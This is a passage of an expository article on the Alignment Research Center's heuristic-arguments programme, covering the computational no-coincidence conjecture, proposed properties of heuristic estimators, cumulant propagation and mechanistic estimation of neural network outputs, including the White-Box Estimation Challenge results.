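The 99% allows for these mistakes. If the checker had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever no input to a circuit produces a given result, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. ARC, like most complexity theorists, believes that NP and coNP are different.

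ARC reached this version after discarding simpler ones. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could handle those without advice by trying a few random inputs. Many ordinary random circuits also give a constant output, so the property isn't surprising. Another version concerned networks with far more triangles than chance would produce. According to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that version turned out to be true for a fairly uninteresting reason, and Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons.

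### Is the conjecture true?

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. In the same discussion, ARC reports that it generated small reversible circuits with property P, and that each had an obvious structure that explained why P held. But small circuits may be a poor guide to large ones. ARC bases its belief about the large ones mostly on Gowers's intuition, and acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

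One commenter argues that some true statements have only absurdly long proofs, and that heuristic arguments won't help because any formal system of them will have similar gaps. Many simple programs also seem to have no explanation of their behavior shorter than the computation itself. Hilton answers that the principle covers only coincidences that are improbable relative to the length of their description, so a program that happens to stop after 100 steps doesn't need an explanation. This excludes most of the commenter's examples, but it only settles which facts need an explanation, not why those explanations should be short.

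ARC thinks the conjecture probably can't be proved from the standard axioms even if it is true, since a proof would have to rule out every lucky circuit. ARC says a refutation might lead it to change its research direction, if the conjecture failed for a reason that matters and not because of a flaw in its wording.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The main progress is a conditional result in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. In 2026, Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* still treated the principle as central. It concedes that heuristic arguments can be badly wrong, but maintains that a more sophisticated argument will explain the failure. It also admits that ARC doesn't fully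 understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify the structure behind a failure and use it to correct the estimate.

The conjecture is only that short explanations exist, and finding them could be much harder. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which one was scrambled. If someone scrambled a circuit with property P in this way, the original circuit, its explanation and a record of the scrambling would together explain why the scrambled circuit also has P, but someone who had only the scrambled circuit might never find them.

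## What must a formal theory of heuristic arguments do?

Computers can check proofs but not yet heuristic arguments. Experts still have to judge whether a list of corrections is complete and whether a new one is legitimate. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues asked whether a program could make these judgements and set out what it would have to do.

### From proof checkers to estimators

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns true, false or no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes the definition of a quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a number. For a statement, the quantity is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the number is a probability. Neither program searches for arguments, so the quality of an estimate is limited by the arguments supplied.

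Unlike a proof checker, an estimator always gives an answer, even with no arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any calculation, the best guess for each of the 20 digits is 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A calculation shows that the digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

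A proof checker needs only one proof, because a valid proof settles the question. A heuristic argument doesn't, so an estimator has to combine all the arguments it receives. Christiano and colleagues work through the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴. If sums of two fourth powers are independent of fourth powers, the chance of a solution in positive whole numbers is about 2.8%. Four further considerations change this figure:

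| Consideration | Revised probability |
|---|---|
| A direct check finds no solution in which the larger of a and b is 6 | 2.3% |
| A solution whose numbers share a factor is a multiple of a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Between a⁴ and 2a⁴, both kinds of number are more common near the bottom | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only the remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have.

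| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a known number is that number | The estimate of 7 is 7, whatever the arguments |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y | The estimates for twin primes in the first and second half of a range add up to the estimate for the whole range |
| Respect for proofs | A proof that X is at least 0 provides an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever else the estimator receives | A list of 1,000 twin pairs below one million keeps the estimate for that range at 1,000 or more |
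| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone | Computing digits of π doesn't change the estimate for twin primes |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing | Pointing out twice that primes are odd doubles the twin-prime estimate only once |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates | Before anyone mentions parity, the chance that n and n+2 are both prime is 1/log²N |

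The first three requirements and the fifth can be stated precisely. The other two remain informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two quantities.

Linearity alone rules out some simple estimators. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Either both are 1, only A is, only B is, or neither is. The provable bounds for each of these four possibilities are 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, although exactly one of the possibilities must be true. A sensible default would be 1/4 each.

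Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also doubted that the six would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

### Why a random model is not enough

Cramér's model turns questions about primes into calculations, but it covers only the primes. Erdős and Ulam needed a different random set to study Fermat's Last Theorem, and neither set helps us estimate whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, gives an output of all zeros. If we follow the computation step by step and treat the inputs to each operation as independent, every output has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one gives all zeros is about 63%. Christiano and colleagues want to derive such arguments from a few general principles, instead of adding a new random model for each subject.

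Number theorists also use judgement to decide which questions Cramér's model suits. They trusted it on short intervals until Maier proved them wrong. The model needs corrections, such as the factor of 1.32 for twin primes, but includes no rule for making them.

Christiano and colleagues warn that a theory would allow arbitrary conclusions if it accepted any correction that someone can prove. Under this rule, we would prove some property of the primes and then treat the primes as a random set with that property. Some of these corrections would be useful. For example, proving that all primes above 2 are odd would improve the twin-prime estimate.

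To see why, take the false claim that there are no twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. In Cramér's model its probability is about one in three. Now take a true fact that is wildly improbable in the model: no even number between 1,000 and 2,000 is prime. Its probability there is about 1 in 10³². Combine them into a single statement:

*Either there are no twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, or no even number between 1,000 and 2,000 is prime.*

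The second half is true, so the whole statement is a provable property of the primes. But the second half almost never holds in the model, so nearly all the random sets that satisfy the statement do so because the first half holds. Restricting the model to sets with this property therefore gives the false claim a probability of almost exactly 1, even though the interval contains four pairs of twin primes.

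The same trick works for any claim about a finite range, as long as the claim is possible in the model and we use a long enough run of even numbers. Building parity into the model first doesn't help, because we can use multiples of 3 instead. No number theorist would accept such an argument, but it is hard to state a rule that rejects it and still accepts the correction for parity. Granville's repair avoids the problem only because he chose which facts to build in.

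### The twin primes as a test

A useful estimator should accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Since nobody has defined a spurious argument, Christiano and colleagues propose testing estimators on cases where any large revision would be astonishing. One such case is the number of twin primes below 2²⁵⁶, which Hardy and Littlewood's formula puts at about 4.9 × 10⁷². To pass, an estimator must satisfy this condition:

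The twin-prime argument has a formal version π such that the estimate stays close to 4.9 × 10⁷² for every set of arguments that includes π.

The estimator must return the right figure when it receives the argument, and must then stay close to it even if someone adds arguments designed to mislead. How close depends on the problem. For twin primes, any revision that didn't become negligible for large ranges would contradict Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture. For SHA-256, arguments that change the probability of an all-zero output by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in cryptography.

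An estimator could pass any fixed list of tests if its author wrote the answers into it. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep a large private set of examples for testing.

The test assumes that experts know which predictions are safe. A list of safe predictions from 1984 might well have included Cramér's prediction that all intervals of length log³x contain about the expected number of primes. An estimator that correctly changed its answer on receiving Maier's argument would then have failed the test. It is useful to measure agreement with expert judgement, but the theory is also supposed to improve on that judgement.

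### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with circuits, which avoid infinite sets and abstract definitions. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. Sampling usually works well, but it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². An argument about the circuit's structure could distinguish them quickly.

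The simplest estimator treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues show how this fails in a circuit with three input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The following gates behave in the same way as theirs:

| Gate | Outputs 1 when | Estimated probability of 1 | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | z₁ and z₃ differ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| p | z₁ or z₂ (or both) is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| q | z₂ or z₃ (or both) is 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
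| u | s and p are both 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| v | s and q are both 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | u and v differ | 30/64 | 16/64 |

Every estimate is right except the last. If u and v were independent, they would differ with probability (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8), or 30/64. But both depend on s, so they tend to be 1 together. They are both 1 for 16/64 of inputs, compared with 9/64 if they were independent. The chance that they differ is the chance that u is 1, plus the chance that v is 1, minus twice the chance that both are:

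24/64 + 24/64 − 32/64 = 16/64.

Tracking how u and v are related therefore removes the error, much as the singular series does for n and n+2. But this requires the fraction of inputs for which u and v are both 1, which is 16/64. Both are 1 exactly when s, p and q are all 1. Suppose we know only how each pair of these three gates is related. Gate s is independent of p and also of q, while p and q are both 1 for 40/64 of inputs. The natural guess is that all three are 1 for half of that, or 20/64. This makes the estimate for the output 8/64, which is closer to the truth than 30/64 but too low. The guess is wrong because s is 1 only two times in five when p and q are both 1, and this relation among all three gates can't be found from the pairs alone.

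Christiano and colleagues think that extending the presumption of independence to such cases is the largest difficulty in formalising heuristic arguments.

### Cumulant propagation and negative probabilities

Their best attempt uses joint cumulants. For two quantities, the joint cumulant is the covariance, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. For three, it is the part of E[XYZ] that the averages and covariances don't account for. A joint cumulant is zero if the quantities are independent, so zero is a natural default for any cumulant that nobody has calculated. The guess of 20/64 above uses this default for the three-way cumulant of s, p and q, whose true value is −4/64.

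Cumulant propagation carries cumulants through a circuit gate by gate. Christiano and colleagues defined it for circuits that add and multiply, with normally distributed inputs. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the program sets all the others to zero. They found that tracking higher-order cumulants kept improving the estimates but required more computing. The method has every property on their list except respect for proofs.

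That exception is serious. Suppose that two bits in a circuit, A and B, disagree for only 5% of inputs, and that B and C also disagree for only 5%. Nobody has tracked how A and C are related. If each bit is 1 half the time, the default makes A and C independent, so they disagree for 50% of inputs. How often does B differ from both of the others? In general this is half of

(how often A and B disagree) + (how often B and C disagree) − (how often A and C disagree),

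which here comes to half of 5% + 5% − 50%, or −20%.

A negative probability is impossible, so the default should have been different. Since A usually equals B, and B usually equals C, A must usually equal C. Christiano and colleagues give a version of this example with continuous quantities, in which the average of a square comes out as −1.2.

They knew how to repair the problem for relations between pairs. A and B have a correlation of 0.9, as do B and C, so the default for A and C should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A and C then disagree on 9.5% of inputs, and B differs from both on 0.25%. The same kind of contradiction arises with higher-order cumulants, but the only repairs they knew for those could take exponentially longer. Replacing every negative answer with zero would be easy, but it would discard everything the arguments had contributed, and simple versions of it violate linearity.

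### When valid arguments mislead

The list deliberately does not require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth. That would be convenient, but no estimator can guarantee it. In the square root example, the true total is 78, but the first calculation moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5. The calculation was correct; the digit just happened to be above average. Likewise, a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solutions, yet the last two considerations in its table raised the probability of one.

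Someone who wants to mislead can exploit this. Nine of the 20 digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If the estimator receives only those nine calculations, it still counts the other eleven digits as 4.5 each and returns 109.5. If it receives only the other eleven calculations, it returns 58.5. The error is greater in longer sums. A million terms that are each +1 or −1 with no pattern typically add up to within about a thousand of zero, but revealing only the positive ones would raise the estimate to about 500,000.

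Choosing the terms at random avoids this problem. If 1,000 randomly chosen terms are all 7, the rest are probably mostly 7 too. Christiano and colleagues don't want their estimator to make this inference, because it would show that a pattern exists without showing what causes it. Their estimator therefore treats each calculation as evidence about that term only, and has no information about how the terms were chosen.

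Letting an opponent reply doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a sum has 100 terms equal to +2 and 200 equal to −1, so its total is 0. Two debaters take turns, one revealing only positive terms and the other only negative ones. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, and it returns to 0 only once the second debater has revealed the remaining 100 terms. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite sum in which the second debater never catches up, so the estimate grows without limit even though the true total is finite. They also describe a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but for which selected arguments can push the estimate back and forth between near −1 and near 1 forever.

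Christiano and colleagues suspect that only badly behaved quantities cause trouble on this scale. If ordinary quantities did too, they say, it would call the whole project into question. Even in the twin-prime test, a selective list can distort the estimate. Hardy and Littlewood's formula predicts 8,248 pairs up to one million. If someone listed all 8,169 actual pairs and no other numbers, an estimator that adjusts one term at a time would return about 16,300. A similar list up to 2²⁵⁶ would have more than 10⁷² entries, so limiting the length of arguments would exclude it. The condition stated by Christiano and colleagues has no such limit, since it covers every set of arguments.

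### Errors that nobody could predict

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* reports that linearity and respect for proofs have "stood the test of time". But these two properties aren't enough. Eric Neyman found an estimator for circuits that has both. It lists the constraints that the two properties impose and uses linear programming to find numbers that satisfy them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out that its estimates can change when it receives an argument with no useful information.

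They looked for an additional property in the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will raise your estimate, you should raise it today. After the calculation for √101, the estimate of the digit sum is 90.5. Suppose we now ask the estimator what it will return once it also has the calculation for √102, without giving it that calculation. It should answer 90.5. If G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, the requirement is

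G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call this iterated estimation. A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates don't help to predict the error either. Both are appealing but hard to use. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own output and handling them separately, which would reveal nothing about its other estimates. The requirement also concerns the program's estimates of its own output, so it does little to determine what the program should return for a simple sum.

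They therefore tried a property called accuracy, which replaces the estimator's opinion of its own errors with an average over many problems. Let X be some simple predictor of Y. An estimator is accurate with respect to X if, on average over the chosen problems,

(Y − estimate of Y) × X = 0.

If this average weren't zero, adding some multiple of X would improve the estimate, so the estimator would not be making full use of X. Suppose each problem is to estimate a sum 2a + 3b, where a and b are random with average zero, and the estimator always returns 3b. Its error is 2a, which averages zero but depends on a, so the estimator isn't accurate with respect to a.

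Accuracy was meant to determine how to merge several arguments into one estimate. If each argument yields its own estimate, linear regression finds the best weighted combination, which is automatically accurate with respect to all of them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried this method on two problems and rejected it.

One task was to estimate the average product of n normally distributed quantities with mean zero. The answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the quantities into pairs. Four quantities give 3 pairings, and 20 give 654,729,075. An argument might add up a large, structured part of this sum. To combine two such arguments by regression, we need to know how many pairings they share, so that we don't count any twice. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that finding this number is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Estimating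 the overlap by sampling works in some cases but can require exponentially many samples.

The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, we choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products for every possible choice. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Three independence assumptions give three estimates, and there are two ways to merge them:

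| | Rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) | Rows (10, 0) and (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True permanent | 10 | 0 |
| R: treat the choices in different rows as independent | 10.5 | 0 |
| C: treat the choices in different columns as independent | 12 | 0 |
| T: ignore both rows and columns | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Merged by regression, R + C − T + 0.5 | 10.5 | −12 |
| Merged by multiplying, R × C / T | 10.08 | 0 |

Regression gives a negative answer for a table with no negative entries, and Christiano, Hilton and colleagues found no natural way to prevent this without losing accuracy. The second merge starts from T and corrects it once for rows and once for columns, as Hardy and Littlewood correct for one prime at a time. It works better on both tables but isn't accurate in their sense, so requiring accuracy rules out what looks like the more sensible method.

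They also object that accuracy depends on which problems we average over. The regression in the table assumes normally distributed entries, and a different assumption would give different weights. This objection seems especially serious for number theory, because there is only one sequence of primes and no obvious collection of alternatives to average it with.

### What remains open

Nobody has found a satisfactory way to state the requirement that an estimator's errors be unpredictable, or an estimator that merges arguments sensibly in general. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also leave open what an estimator should do with cherry-picked arguments. One partial remedy is to penalize each argument for every calculation it presents, so that a short explanation scores better than a long list of convenient terms. This would help people search for good arguments, but bad ones would still mislead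 the estimator.

By the time the 2024 paper appeared, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly moved on to describing the statistics of a neural network's internal values, layer by layer. One ARC researcher, giving a personal view, describes a later plan to detect structure as training adds it to a network and give that structure to an estimator as advice. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) credits Christiano, Neyman and Xu with asking whether a general framework exists, but its own method is for one kind of network with random weights.

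## How is the same assumption used to analyse neural networks?

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps, arranged in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total to get its own number. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights. ARC has mostly studied the multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

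The task is to estimate a network's average output from its weights and a description of its inputs. In ARC's work the inputs are usually independent and standard normal. The probability of a rare output is also an average, because we can count 1 when the output occurs and 0 otherwise. The usual method is sampling, where we run the network on N random inputs and average the results. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, regardless of the network's complexity.

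### Two neurons

Let x be a standard normal variable, and let two neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Each has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If we presume that they are independent, the average of ab should be 0.399², or about 0.159. But x and −x are never both positive, so ab is always 0. Presuming independence fails here for the same reason as it does for the consecutive numbers n and n+1. If we also record the covariance of a and b, which is about −0.159, and add it to the estimate, we get exactly 0.

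The mistake affects later neurons that use both numbers. Suppose one computes c = ReLU(a + b − 1). We can estimate the average of c by treating a + b as normally distributed, with the correct mean and our best estimate of its variance. If we presume that a and b are independent, we estimate the variance as 0.682, but it is actually 0.363.

| What we track | Estimated average of c |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, with a and b presumed independent | 0.238 |
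| The covariance of a and b as well | 0.153 |
| The third-order cumulant of a + b as well | 0.165 |
| True value | 0.167 |

The third-order cumulant helps because a + b equals |x|, which has a lopsided distribution that no normal distribution can match.

### Carrying cumulants through the layers

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced for circuits in 2022, does this for every neuron. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs and works out those of each layer in turn until it reaches the mean of the output. It doesn't run the network on any particular input.

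The weighted sums are easy, because the cumulants of a sum follow exactly from the cumulants of its parts. ReLU is harder. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, replaces it with a series of polynomials chosen to fit well when the neuron's input is roughly normal. If two neurons have inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance r, the covariance of their outputs is

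r/4 + 0.0796r² + 0.0066r⁴ + …

In a random network with 256 neurons per layer, r is typically around 1/16 for two different neurons, and the first term alone is within about 2% of the answer. This approximation improves as the network gets wider. But for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, r is 1. The first term then gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network doesn't help. Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the network grew wider.

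A layer of n neurons has about n² covariances and n³ third-order cumulants, so tracking cumulants of every order is infeasible. The user chooses a maximum order K, and the program sets nearly all cumulants above that order to zero. K therefore determines how much dependence the program tracks before it presumes independence.

### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks whose weights are independent random numbers, as they usually are before training. They estimated the average output of each particular network, given its weights. The average over all possible weights is easy to find because it is zero by symmetry.

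They proved that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows, if the number of layers stays fixed. Storing the cumulants in compressed form reduces computing time by a further factor of about n when K is 3 or more. To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the compressed method takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem requires ε² to be at most about 1/n² and covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

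The experiments used ReLU. Wu and colleagues obtained the "true" averages by running each network on about 17 billion random inputs. They then compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a given error. At width 256, the results depended heavily on depth:

| Hidden layers | Compressed cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
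| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling at K = 4 |

On networks with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

These comparisons count operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling. Steps that account for few of the operations take most of the time, and ARC made no serious attempt to speed them up. This seems fixable, unlike the dependence on depth.

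### Rare outputs

Sampling is worst at estimating small probabilities. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and seeing one would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three chances separately takes only about three million samples.

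The saving requires the conditions to be independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate, and estimating the three probabilities separately would not reveal the mistake. ARC therefore wants to derive the independence from an understanding of the network's structure.

To test rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in their four-layer networks with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave their method, cumulant propagation, about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples. For outputs with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would usually produce no such output, giving an estimate of zero. About once in a hundred attempts, it would produce one, giving an estimate 100 times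 too high. Cumulant propagation outperformed all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

In a 2025 paper, ARC researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had already tried to estimate how likely a small language model was to produce a particular rare word when its input was random text from a specified distribution. One of their methods splits the model's final internal values into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that the parts are independent. It then pairs the first part from each sample with the second part from every other. If the parts are independent, 10,000 samples provide 100 million combinations, so the method can estimate much smaller probabilities.

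This beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. It searches for inputs that produce the rare word, then corrects for having favoured them. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the work, also reports that methods with access to the model's internals beat naive sampling. The experiments are good evidence that looking inside a model helps, but weaker evidence for presuming independence, since importance sampling didn't rely on it.

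### Deeper networks

In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on these estimates for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible methods would not use sampling.

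The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, explains why methods based on cumulants did poorly. Tracking only means and covariances gave errors about 40 times larger than plain sampling. Adding third-order cumulants helped by a factor of 46 at 4 layers, but only 1.3 at 32. Small errors in the estimated means neither grew nor shrank from one layer to the next, so they accumulated.

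One team also found that neurons near the ReLU threshold tend to switch on together, increasingly so in deeper layers. An estimate that treats each neuron separately can't represent this. The team's entry used a quick normal approximation to find neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, and used its samples on the uncertain ones. It had the smallest error of any published entry before adjusting for the amount of computation used. Other teams likewise used approximate cumulants to reduce sampling noise rather than to replace sampling. The survey doesn't describe how the leading entries worked, because the teams behind them published nothing.

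The result for 32 layers fits a conjecture in Wu and colleagues' paper that the squared error for L hidden layers is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. L/n was 1/64 in their four-layer tests and 1/8 in the contest's first phase, so for K = 3 the bound is 512 times larger in the contest.

AIcrowd made the second phase's networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This brought the ratio of depth to width, L/n, back to 1/64. During that phase, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, described a third-order cumulant method then ranked about tenth. So the method seems to need a network that is wide relative to its depth, not just a shallow one. No one yet knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, even for random weights.

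### What makes an estimate mechanistic?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls cumulant propagation a "mechanistic" method and sampling a non-mechanistic one. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. It illustrates the rule with the Liouville function λ(n), which is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ(n) for n up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion.

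Suppose we choose 1,000 of these numbers at random, and 520 have λ = +1 and 480 have λ = −1, so the values add up to 40. Sampling treats the 1,000 numbers as representative and returns 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that knowing the value at one number doesn't help predict the value at another. It therefore counts each unchecked number as 0 and returns 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

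If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, the true average has a magnitude of around 0.00003, so the mechanistic estimate is much better than sampling. But if λ were −1 for every number, sampling would correctly return −1, while the mechanistic estimator would return about −0.000001. ARC accepts this failure because, by the no-coincidence principle, such a pattern should have an explanation that someone could give to the estimator.

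A mechanistic estimator can use randomness. The one above chose its 1,000 numbers at random, but it still counts as mechanistic because it drew no conclusion from them about the rest. Avoiding randomness is also not enough to make a method mechanistic. Two teams in the contest replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions, but they still took the network's behaviour on those inputs as typical, so ARC's rule would arguably exclude their method.

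As ARC remarks, the independence of the values of λ is unproved. It would not follow from the Riemann hypothesis, though ARC says it would. The hypothesis is equivalent to a bound of roughly square-root size on the sum of these values, like the one for the sum of μ(n) in Mertens's problem. Values can have a small sum without being independent, as in the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, …, whose sums never exceed 1 although each value determines the next.

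Independence between nearby values is a separate conjecture, due to Sarvadaman Chowla. It implies, for example, that λ(n)·λ(n+2) averages to zero in the long run, and no known argument derives this from the Riemann hypothesis. The slip does not affect ARC's example, because the error of the estimate depends only on the sum of the unchecked values. It would matter for an estimate of the average of λ(n)·λ(n+2), which involves the same kind of link between n and n+2 that could make the prediction for twin primes wrong.

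### The matching sampling principle

Sampling has the advantage of working without any understanding of the network. If a network's average output is 0.49 and a simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5, about 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

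In ARC's statement of the principle, every type of network has an estimator, and every choice of weights has a piece of advice at most a constant times as long as the list of weights. If the estimator has as much time as N runs of the network, up to a constant factor, its squared error should be no larger than the expected squared error from N samples. The estimator must also be mechanistic, but "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so the conjecture has none either.

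As stated, this requirement would be too easy to satisfy, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator receives c and must estimate the average output over all x, and its error is averaged over random contexts. With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ questions, far too many for the advice to list the answers, so it has to describe something about the network that helps with most of them.

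ARC believes the principle because it thinks outrageous coincidences have explanations. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, and the simple estimate is 50%. Perhaps several gates are correlated because they share an input, and the advice can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. The advice then needs to specify only that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 settings. If it had time for only half of them, it would check those and count the rest as 50%, which is still slightly better than sampling.

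There must also be a way to find useful advice. A second version of the principle adds a program that monitors training and writes the advice as it proceeds, taking about as long as the training itself. The estimator may have to use this advice without verifying it. Suppose a training program tries a million random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's average is high by luck, so it has no structural explanation. The monitoring program can report how the training program chose the weights, but the estimator can't verify the report from the weights alone.

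ARC has found estimators that match sampling for several random problems besides wide networks. One estimates the chance that every neuron in a single random ReLU layer outputs zero. If the neurons were independent, the chance for k neurons would be 1/2ᵏ. ARC's method starts from the constant 1 and adds one neuron at a time, keeping the best approximation by a polynomial of limited degree at each step. Similar methods estimate how often random logical formulas are true and the permanents of random matrices of +1s and −1s. None of these problems needs advice, because random weights have no special structure to point out. These results support the idea that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling, but they hardly test the claim about advice.

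With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC had also hoped for a stronger result, that some mechanistic estimator always has squared errors that shrink fast enough for the corresponding sum to be finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that this conjecture holds for random logical formulas and two other kinds of problem, but is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof. The disproof does not affect the original principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to match sampling.

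### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation relies on randomness that training destroys. In a random network, high-order cumulants are small, so the program can safely ignore them. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the low-order cumulants don't show which ones.

ARC's most direct attempt to analyse a trained network concerns an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and only the weights out of it are trained. ARC reported in November 2025 that it could describe the function such a network computes by a set of coefficient tables small enough to store in the advice. It believed that a program could learn these tables during training. The network's average output depends on an infinite sum of combinations of the tables. ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it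 had no efficient method for more moderate sizes. A full solution would still not cover networks in which training changes every layer.

Wu and colleagues also used cumulant propagation to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. They adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce an error that was estimated rather than measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network's weights stopped being random.

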